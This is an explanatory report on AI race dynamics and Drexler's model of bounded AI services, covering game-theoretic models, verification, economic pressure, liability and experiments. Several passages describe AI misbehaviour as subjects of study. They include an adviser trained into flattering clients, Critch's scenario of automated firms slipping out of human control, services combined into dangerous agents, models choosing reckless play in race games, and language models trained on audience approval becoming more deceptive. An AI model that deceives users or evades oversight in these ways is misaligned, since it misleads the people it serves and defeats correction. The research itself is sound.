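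Spreading capability widely also adds competitors, though, which can make developers less willing to slow down. In Gan's model, going from one rival to three roughly doubles the safety benefit that a developer demands before it accepts a month's delay. With three rivals, the developer demands a benefit of 10.6%, but this would fall to 1% if speed no longer helped anyone win a prize. Spreading capability would therefore be worth the added competition if it removed the prize for being first, but not if it only brought more developers into the same contest.

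Equal rivals could also still destroy each other if attack were easier than defence. Drexler therefore proposes using advanced services to strengthen defence in advance. In the report's afterword, he expects increasingly general services to exist before advanced general-purpose agents do, which would give people powerful tools while they prepared. The preparation would have several parts:

1. AI systems compete to invent attacks and defences in simulations that favour the attacker.
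2. Governments or other bodies build the defences that succeed, with resources to spare.
3. Surveillance of physical activity sets an upper limit on the threat that any untrusted actor could pose.
4. Security services block threats before they grow.

Drexler concludes that a world prepared in this way could live with hostile states, and even with superintelligent agents that don't share human values, without putting one AI in charge of everything.

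Strong defences would make dominance less rewarding and coming second less dangerous. In the 2013 race model with public capabilities, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses 30% of the maximum safety level when enmity is 1. If strong defences lowered enmity to 0.3 because the loser no longer feared subjection, the same leader would choose the maximum level.

Drexler calls this an abstract sketch and sets aside the politics of getting there, which may be the hardest part. He assumes that nobody opposes the preparations, but a state that saw its rival building a nearly perfect defence might suspect that the rival planned to attack once it was protected. Surveillance thorough enough to detect every serious threat would also give great power to whoever ran it.

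### Why rivals might choose to cooperate

Drexler concedes in *The Open Agency Model* that making catastrophic goals impossible to achieve may take more coordination than people can easily manage. In later essays, he looks for ways to make coordination more attractive. The introduction to the series, *AI Prospects*, argues that although competition limits what rivals can do in the near term, AI expands what they could eventually achieve. If rivals understood what was achievable, they might want different things.

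Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) illustrates this with two great powers, which can either cooperate on secure defence or try to dominate. A's payoff comes first:

| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks dominance** | 100, −100 | Anywhere from −100 to 100 for each |

Drexler argues that well-informed states that trusted each other would cooperate, but that states now dismiss this option because they think secure defence is technically impossible. Taken literally, however, his matrix is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by seeking dominance whatever its rival does. Dominating a cooperative rival is worth 5 more than cooperating with it, and if the rival seeks dominance, doing the same yields 0 on average, while cooperating yields −100.

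The temptation to seek dominance is small, and a little doubt about success removes it. If a bid for dominance over a cooperative rival has more than a 2.5% chance of failing, with a loss of 100, it is worth less than cooperation, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) argues that such doubt will last, because even experts disagree about what AI can do now and rivals do some of their research in secret.

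Doubt alone doesn't create much trust. With a 10% chance of failure, A should cooperate only if it is at least 87% sure that B will too. But if good defences reduce A's loss when it cooperates alone from 100 to 10, A needs to be only 40% sure. The argument therefore depends heavily on defence, which makes cooperation less dangerous for a state that has misjudged its rival.

The small gap between 95 and 100 comes from an older idea. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. A 2024 essay with the same title explains the reasoning. It values resources on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is worth the same amount. For two sides that each start with half of the total, the table compares keeping an equal share of a larger total with seizing 90% of it. A side that tries to seize 90% and fails is left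 with only what it had at the start.

| Growth in total resources | Gain from an equal share, compared with the gain from 90% | Highest risk of failure at which a grab is worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 59% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% | 8% |

When there is far more to share, each side has more to lose by fighting and relatively little to gain. This argument is weaker if people value resources on a logarithmic scale, because moving from a 50% share to 90% then adds the same value however large the total is. Drexler replies that people judge gains relative to what they have now. Someone with $100,000 a year would care more about doubling it than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. This is probably true of most people but less clearly true of companies, because shareholders with diversified holdings may value each extra dollar of a company's profit almost equally.

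Drexler also admits that abundance does little to satisfy people who want power over others, and that his argument requires leaders to face one large choice instead of many small ones. AI races look more like a long series of small choices, in which each new model brings a modest advantage and the thousandfold gain remains far off.

A state that sees the benefits of cooperation may have a rival that doesn't. *Coercive Cooperation* suggests pressing the rival towards an agreement that serves both. Drexler borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which is a promise to punish, and a warning, which describes what will follow in any case. "If we both keep racing, either of us could be destroyed" is a warning, so the rival doesn't have to believe any promise. Drexler would also give arms makers and intelligence agencies new work on defence and verification, so they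 have less reason to resist.

Each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping such an agreement. Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, proposes structured transparency, in which an inspector learns the answer to an agreed question and little else. For example, a monitoring system in a data centre might report only whether a training run had passed an agreed size, without revealing the model or its uses. Inspectors would then notice a secret sprint sooner. This could also make inspection more acceptable to an army that wants to keep its other secrets. But both sides would have to trust the monitoring system, and building a reliable one would be difficult.

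These proposals rely heavily on abilities that AI may have in the future. Drexler calls it a truism that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", but most of the problem is getting them into position before an attack. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he says little about when people would want agents anyway, or how concentrated the AI economy might become. A commenter there recalls that Drexler came last in a comparison of forecasts seven futurists made in 1995, partly because he expected advanced nanotechnology by 2026. Another replies that Drexler has almost entirely stopped predicting dates. His later essays are more useful as an account of what rivals could aim for than as a forecast of what they will do.

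### What remains dangerous

Drexler doesn't claim that services are safe in themselves. Advanced services would make it easier to build the risky agents he considers unnecessary, and he expects somebody to build them unless others prevent it. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, because there is no sharp line between services and agents. Drexler thinks agents are particularly difficult to deal with when people deliberately build them to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

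Competition can also lead a service to manipulate people even when it performs only its assigned task. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a plan worth 10 to a client who follows it and nothing to one who doesn't. If the adviser describes the plan honestly, half of its clients accept. If it flatters them and hides the drawbacks, 90% do. If developers train the adviser to produce the best average result, honesty earns 5 and flattery earns 9, so the adviser will learn to manipulate clients. Drexler proposes scoring the adviser only on how well the plan works when a client accepts it. Both descriptions then earn 10, so training no longer favors manipulation.

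This remedy works only if developers want to use it. If they compete for users and judge their systems by popularity, they again have a reason to build systems that flatter. Drexler compares this with news stories that spread because they are exciting, true or not. A developer that insisted on honest advice could lose customers to one that told them what they wanted to hear, so this part of the trap remains even if no AI system has dangerous goals.

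Drexler also expects people to use AI services to do deliberate harm in ways nobody has yet imagined. He hopes other services will detect and stop them.

### Services that a provider can withdraw

A hosted service runs on computers that the provider controls, and customers reach it over the internet. Because every request and answer passes through those computers, the provider can look for signs of misuse, limit how much one customer can do, close an account, or replace a faulty model for everyone at once. Developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot, lose these options once people have downloaded the weights.

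Drexler's reasoning about pooled experience shows how useful central control can be. Suppose a million copies of an AI agent are working and one makes an error that no copy has made before. If the provider immediately corrects it in all of them, each copy had only a one-in-a-million chance of being the one that failed. But if each copy would make the error about once a year and the correction takes a day, roughly 2,700 copies will make it before they are corrected. Even an immediate correction comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

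Hosting AI as a service can make it easier for developers in a race to be cautious. A provider can offer the service to a few customers, watch what happens and expand access gradually, instead of trying to find every fault before release. If something goes wrong, the provider can withdraw the service and restore it later, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, though withdrawing it is harder once customers are paying.

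Monitoring also has gaps. A criminal can divide a task among several providers, so that each sees only a harmless-looking part, or switch to an open-weight model. Businesses with confidential data may not want a provider to read their requests. Hosting also doesn't let anyone monitor the provider itself, so rivals worried about a secret sprint would still need something like an embedded evaluator.

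## How might competition undo the safety of AI services?

An AI service stays bounded because a developer limits its task and, often, a person approves what it does. Both limits take time and money. If a rival can sell something faster or cheaper by loosening them, customers have a reason to prefer riskier systems, and Drexler's hope that unsafe development would be mainly a problem of bad actors no longer holds.

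### Why tools might turn into agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will loosen these limits. A tool AI works out the best action and reports it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent AI takes the action itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could stay in tool form, because in most software choosing an action is easy to separate from carrying it out.

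Branwen replies that keeping a person between the two steps becomes a bigger disadvantage as AI improves. The faster the AI works, the larger the share of the total time a person's approval takes up, as with checks on automated research.

The person may also stop improving the decisions. When people first played chess in partnership with computers, they chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Drexler expects leaders to keep strategic decisions because choosing among an AI's excellent options takes little time, but in chess the human choice eventually made the play worse. Chess has a fixed goal, though, while a company or a country also has to decide what it wants, and better calculation doesn't settle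 that.

Branwen also argues that agents learn more because they can choose what to try next. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. YouTube made a similar change when it began training its system on the longer-term effects of its recommendations, rather than only to predict which video a user would watch next. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Users still saw a list of suggested videos, which shows that a tool can become more like an agent without looking different to its customers.

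In simulations by the policy research organisation RAND, an economy that embraces AI agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster, on average, than one that limits AI to tools, and is three times as large by 2045. (A constant gap of that size would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, so a few very fast simulations may be raising the average.) The comparison assumes that researchers solve the safety problems of agents. A country that doubts this has to weigh growth against danger while its rivals do the same.

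### What critics of CAIS expected

Several of Drexler's critics think unified systems will also do the work better. In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo gives the example of writing that critique, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. Ngo had formed this impression from conversations and reading, kept revising it along the way, and doesn't see how separate services could have divided up the task. A service that coordinated all the others would need a broad understanding of the world and long-running plans, which would make it much like the agent that CAIS is meant to make unnecessary.

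Ngo also expects companies to remove people to become more efficient. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The remaining services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

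In his summary of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that in image recognition and other fields, systems trained as a whole have beaten systems assembled from separate parts. He therefore expects services to come first and integrated systems to replace them gradually at most tasks. But he thinks it reasonable to expect that even these systems will specialise in bounded tasks and won't search broadly for long-term plans. Drexler answered that unified agents seem simpler and more efficient only because their workings are out of sight.

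In the discussion below that summary, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked why somebody couldn't create a dangerous agent by connecting a planning service to one that carries out plans and giving them access to the internet. Drexler's proposed defences have to be prepared before such agents exist, and this shortcut would leave hardly any time. Shah replied that people or other AI systems could at least inspect the plan as it passed between the two services, but Dai was imagining somebody in a hurry who had removed that step. Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments for a delay weren't strong enough to convince everyone. Drexler's 2023 retrospective, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, accepts that in a world of AI services, dangerous superintelligent agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

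By late 2026, Branwen and Drexler had each been partly right. Companies have built agents for long tasks, as Branwen predicted, and a few general models do much of the work that Drexler expected many specialised systems to do. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* describes the neglect of foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, as the main gap in Drexler's report, which gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. But developers sell access to these models as services and run them in teams, which resembles the division of roles in Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*.

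Such a team may offer less protection than separate services, because its members can share weaknesses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same error only 1% of the time, but two copies of one model might both miss nearly 10%. Customers could have models from competing developers check each other, though buying the whole team from one developer is simpler.

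### Is it cheaper to keep checking?

One reply to Branwen is that businesses will limit agents' autonomy to save money. *On economics of ASI agents* argues that the main cost of complex tasks is the time people spend checking the results, and that this favours short, bounded jobs.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through eight hours of work without a serious mistake, and that this chance halves with every further eight hours. The agent costs $10 an hour, and a person charges $100 to check each attempt. A 40-hour project attempted in a single run succeeds one time in 32, so it costs $16,000 on average. Splitting it into five eight-hour pieces, and checking each attempt at a piece, lowers the average cost to $1,800. A person charging $100 an hour would do the whole project for $4,000.

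The comparison changes as agents improve:

| Length of work the agent completes half the time | One 40-hour run | Five checked pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $16,000 | $1,800 |
| 38 hours | $1,040 | $1,040 |
| 200 hours | $570 | $930 |

Businesses would then drop the intermediate checks to save money, even if nobody had decided that safety mattered less. But the example assumes that checking a finished project costs no more than checking one piece of it. If checking the whole project took five times as long, splitting the work into short pieces would always be cheaper. Human checkpoints are therefore likely to disappear first in fields such as software, where automatic tests can show whether the finished product works but may not show whether it is safe.

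Checking can also become too expensive to do at all. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper in which the cost of automating work falls exponentially while the cost of verifying it depends on slow humans. A careful company could refuse to use unchecked work, but it would have to compete with companies that used it.

### Harm without a culprit

Even if every service does its own job acceptably, the economy they form could drift away from what people need. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter who carries out its steps. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person rejoins them, and it hardly matters who is in front. Changing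 the whole group's mind can be easier than keeping one member away.

In Critch's "production web", competition to produce more keeps the process going:

1. Technology companies sell software that advises managers, who find that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry.
3. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with each other at increasing speed. With robotic factories, they eventually need nothing from companies outside their network.
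4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have no human workers left. The workers receive generous retirement packages.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records that would show them what is going on.
6. Company boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so competition law, which looks for harm to consumers, finds nothing wrong.
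7. People realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them.
8. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch also tells versions of the story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in which banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. In the version with stronger governments, countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, until stricter countries loosen theirs or lose influence. All the versions end the same way, so Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company or AI system may not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

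The story is least convincing where the companies stop serving their owners. Some readers objected that an AI chief executive that did what its shareholders wanted would make as much money as possible, spend it on them, and warn the board of the coming disaster. If it did none of this, they argued, the story would be about a faulty AI system, and competition would be a secondary cause. Critch answered that boards would already have told their systems to act too fast to consult them, because every other board had done the same.

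Simple arithmetic supports part of each view. Suppose automated companies grow by 30% a year if they reinvest everything. A company that gives 1% of that investment to people instead grows by 29.7%, and after 30 years it is still 93% as large as its rivals. But if waiting for human approval cuts a company's growth to 20%, it is less than half their size after ten years. Competing companies could therefore easily afford to pay people, but could rarely let them make decisions. People might live well, but they would have little power to object if the payments stopped.

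*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this argument to culture and politics. Institutions look after people partly because they need them, for example as workers and taxpayers. If AI systems can take over these roles, institutions will need people less, and people who lose influence in one area will find it harder to resist losing it in others. A government might try to protect jobs, for instance, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to persuade it not to.

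Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. They include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it. Drawing on a history of military technology, Jedlička compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. People also react to what they expect, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did, so the prospect of superhuman AI could cause a sudden upheaval before the technology arrives.

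This makes an unnoticed decline less likely. It doesn't show that the opposition would win, particularly if each country feared that giving in would put it behind the others. Jedlička also doesn't claim that the conflict would end well.

### What customers can copy

Selling access to a model also lets rivals send it large numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, can transfer much of the stronger model's skill to a rival that hasn't done the research behind it.

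The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

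Each side benefits from its own account, since blaming distillation draws attention away from any weakness in American chip controls, and playing it down gives Chinese engineers more of the credit. How much American developers could gain by restricting access depends on how much distillation has narrowed the gap. If their lead had shrunk from twelve months to six and distillation explained five of the six months lost, blocking it might restore most of the lead, but if it explained only one, the lead would stay short. A gap that widened after providers tightened access would support the American view.

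A shorter lead affects caution differently in different kinds of race. In the 2013 race model, when teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

The moratorium model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a more mixed result. If distillation removes a lead of 0.2, the leader would pause alone only if a catastrophe were at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, up from 1.4 times. But the laggard would join a mutual pause at 1.6 times, down from 3.6. Distillation could therefore make the United States less willing to pause alone and China more willing to join a mutual pause.

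When developers compete for sales, copying can make testing less expensive, because a rival can distil a model only after its developer gives customers access. Suppose a rival's own research would match a new model in twelve months. If the leader spends three of those months on extra tests, it sells alone for nine months instead of twelve. But if the rival can copy the model four months after its release, the leader sells alone for four months however long it tests, within reason, so testing delays that income without reducing it. However, four months' income pays for less research, including safety research, and other leading developers may reach the market first without copying anyone.

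Distillation therefore gives a developer another reason to delay releasing its best model or to keep it for internal research. A distilled copy also lacks the original's monitoring and account limits, so as more capability leaks through copying, a careful provider's control over its own customers does less to protect everyone else.

### Many makers, little responsibility

An AI product often passes through several companies before anyone uses it. For example, one company trains a general model, another adapts it for hospitals, and a hospital's staff use it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know most about how they will use a system but may not know its weaknesses, so no single party has all the information. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a term for this problem, the "accountability horizon". A company can see the partners it has contracts with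 but little beyond them.

Sharing responsibility can leave nobody with enough reason to act. Suppose a fix costs $40,000 and would prevent $100,000 of harm. If four companies would each pay a quarter of the damages, the fix would save each one only $25,000, so none of them will pay for it unless they agree to share the cost.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accident law to such cases. If several parties can reduce a risk, a rule that leaves one of them with no liability encourages that party to do too little. Current rules can make the supervisor who approved the last step liable, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. Tsoy assumes an extreme case, in which the provider bears none of the costs of accidents.

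A weak safety rule imposed on the wrong company can make a product less safe than having no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with an economic model of two companies. A provider develops a general-purpose AI model with some level of safety, and a specialist can then raise that level for its own market. The two companies share the product's revenue, which equals its final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

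If they share the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.4. The rule looks harmless, since the product already exceeds that level. But the provider can now add nothing and rely on the specialist to do all the work, because the specialist would rather do so than leave the market. Final safety falls to 0.4. The formulas of Laufer and colleagues give these results for an equal split:

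| Minimum level of safety | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Provider 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

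If the companies split revenue equally, a rule for the specialist backfires when it requires more than 0.375 but less than 0.5. A lower requirement doesn't backfire, because the provider would lose too much revenue by adding nothing, and a higher one raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share. They find the same effect in simulations where the companies also invest in performance.

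Suitable rules for both companies double the level of safety and leave both with higher profits. The companies couldn't achieve this with a promise, because the specialist would gain by breaking it. Once the provider had added 0.5 to safety, the specialist would make a profit of 0.31 by adding only 0.25, but a profit of 0.25 by keeping its word. This is a prisoner's dilemma between business partners, and it gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

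The model assumes that customers pay for every improvement in safety, that a regulator can measure it, and that the specialist can make up for whatever the provider neglects. The last assumption seems reasonable for bad medical advice but less so for a general AI model that deceives its users, because a small software company might be unable to detect or correct the deception. The model also has only one provider. With several, specialists could leave a provider that did too little, but a provider could also lose business to a cheaper and less careful rival.

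European law has started to assign duties to different companies in the chain. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. A revised product liability directive makes manufacturers of defective components and software liable even if they weren't negligent. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that each participant should answer for the layers it controls, and that a provider shouldn't escape responsibility just because a contract names another company as the system's owner. Such a rule would give the provider in the example a reason to keep investing, if a court could work out which layer had failed.

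### When services help and when they hurt

Whether services ease a race or intensify it depends on what their limits cost and who pays when they fail:

| Services ease the pressure if | Services add to the pressure if |
|---|---|
| Bounded products work about as well as agents | Agents win customers by working faster with less supervision |
| Mistakes cost a business more than the checks that prevent them | Checks take up most of the time, and strangers bear the harm |
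| Capability spreads so widely that coming first is worth little | Copying shortens leads, but coming first still decides who wins |
| Every company in the chain pays for failures in its own part | One company bears the liability and the others rely on it |

Some of these conditions conflict. A provider that keeps its best model to itself prevents copying, but makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. Strict liability makes a provider more careful, but it might lead the provider to stop supplying independent specialists and instead sell complete agents that it controls from start to finish.

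The conditions will also differ between services. A hospital that buys a diagnostic service has patients who can sue, doctors who can check the results, and little to gain from getting an answer a second sooner. AI research inside a frontier developer is at the other extreme. Its success is often easy to measure, human checks slow it down, and there may be no outside customer to complain. Drexler thought this research could safely run at full speed, but its speed also sets the pace of competition between developers.

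## How do people and AI agents behave in experiments on racing and shared work?

Race models and arguments about AI services depend on assumptions about how people and AI agents behave. Researchers can't repeat a real AI race under controlled conditions, so they test these assumptions with games, role-play and simulated workplaces.

### A race played by people and by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a race game that people had already played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In the basic version, two players each run a company. Each round, the players simultaneously choose Safe, which moves a player forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves a player forward 1.5 steps. If both play Safe, each player earns 1 that round, and if both play Unsafe, each earns 2. If only one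 plays Unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. These payoffs already include a cost of 1 for playing Safe.

The race has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players get 50 each. But a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

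In the game, a setback hurts only the winner, and a loser keeps its earnings however reckless it was. In most of the race models, by contrast, a catastrophe ruins everyone. The game therefore resembles a developer risking its own reputation more than one risking everyone's survival.

This is how often people and five of the models played Unsafe in the two-player game:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
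|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The figures for people come from about 340 paid online participants and leave out the first round. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

People in the human experiment were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. A test of each person's willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either. The rival's previous move mattered much more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. The researchers found this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs to be tested in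 a new experiment.

Playing Unsafe can be reasonable even at a maximum risk of 90%. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe, a player that chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback. Its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if it also plays Safe throughout and ties. The maximum risk may have made so little difference because a small lapse adds little risk and even a tiny lead is enough to win the whole prize.

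Pham and colleagues describe the models' policies as "extreme" because each model keeps to a narrow band of behaviour, often near one end of the range. People's behaviour spanned almost the whole range at every level of risk. When the researchers sorted players by their sequences of moves, 39% of people and 99% of GPT-5 nano's players fell into a group they called cautious starters. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%.

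GPT-5.4 nano's averages are close to the human ones, but it seems to have reached them differently. In a statistical model that predicted each move, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. An agent that ignores its rival's moves won't respond to the rival's restraint, so people and GPT-5.4 nano could react very differently to an attempt at cooperation despite their similar averages.

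Pham and colleagues also ran races with more players, using the two OpenAI models:

| Players | GPT-5 nano plays Unsafe | GPT-5.4 nano plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model played steadily more recklessly as the number of players grew, or more cautiously as the maximum risk rose. The first finding is weak evidence against the theoretical result that extra developers make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs also change with the number of players. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 a round in a race of two but loses 0.2 a round in a race of five.

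It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The models in the tables may have done better, but their moves alone don't show whether they were weighing the risks.

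The models' strong response to instructions may be the most useful result for an economy of AI services. When the researchers added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, Unsafe play was between 51 and 98 percentage points higher with the most daring description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. A customer might therefore be able to make an agent reckless with a sentence or two, so an agent that is cautious by default offers little protection if customers are under pressure to win.

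### When many agents think alike

Similar behaviour among AI agents matters more if a few models run most services, because the agents' mistakes won't cancel out. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose between roads after getting the same warning about other drivers. Agents running on the same model tended to react alike and left the better road underused. Of 240 people, 129 averaged under 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did. In one mixed group, people averaged 44 minutes and agents averaged 80.

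*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar problem and a simple partial remedy. Nine agents each decided whether to send a job to one of two services, and a good split let them complete eight jobs. Groups wasted less capacity when each agent got a different random number than when all nine got the same one. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a reason to act differently, even though the numbers contained no information about the services.

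Both experiments had a fixed best split that a central planner could have found immediately. Real markets change, and prices would lead some agents to go elsewhere. But if the agents all see the same price and respond in the same way, they may crowd into the other service.

### What happens when people role-play the race

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s, includes spies, elections and broken treaties, which simple games leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

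Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, a team divides its research effort among possible advances and takes up to two policy actions, such as recruiting scientists, passing a law or launching a cyberattack. The team can keep either its research or its actions secret. The most advanced technologies in the game are a goal-driven AGI and Drexler's comprehensive AI services. When a team develops one of them, a dice roll helps decide whether that technology is safe.

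The same things happened again and again:

- When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own plans.
- Most teams said one thing in public and did another in secret. In one example, a company signed a treaty against advancing the frontier before safety research was complete, then carried on secretly.
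- Companies moved faster than governments could make rules, and governments mostly reacted to the last problem.
- Countries negotiated seriously only near the end, when they had too little time. Those talks usually failed, and when they produced a hasty agreement, somebody often broke it.
- The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everyone. If three systems each have an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 51%. Games went best when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

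These lessons aren't independent evidence for the race models. The three people who ran the games had helped design them, and they wrote the paper with a colleague who led them through a structured review of their memories. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to do so. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so slow governments are partly an assumption of the game.

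The approaching end of a game can also encourage betrayal. A player who breaks a treaty in the last half hour doesn't have to deal with the angry allies and damaged reputation that a real government would face afterward.

An earlier paper on the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), lists more modest aims, such as finding plausible futures and critical decision points, and teaching participants. Role-play is good at this because it can reveal that a plan has no way to deal with secret research, or that negotiators always start too late. But it can't show how often real leaders would cheat. The facilitators became more worried about a war over AI, which could reflect what they learned or how vivid the games were.

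### Training models to please an audience

Drexler's imaginary adviser learned to flatter its clients because flattery got better results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether something similar happens to real language models. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories, and told them to stay truthful.

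For each product, candidate or story, a language model wrote competing texts. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose the text they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning text. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They compared the trained models with the originals on new material and used another language model to check for false or harmful content.

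These are the results for the variant that used comments. A model that had gained nothing would win 50% of the time:

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive texts before training | Deceptive texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
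| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

"Deceptive" here means misrepresenting a product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two tasks. El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across all these measures and both kinds of training, undesirable content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons.

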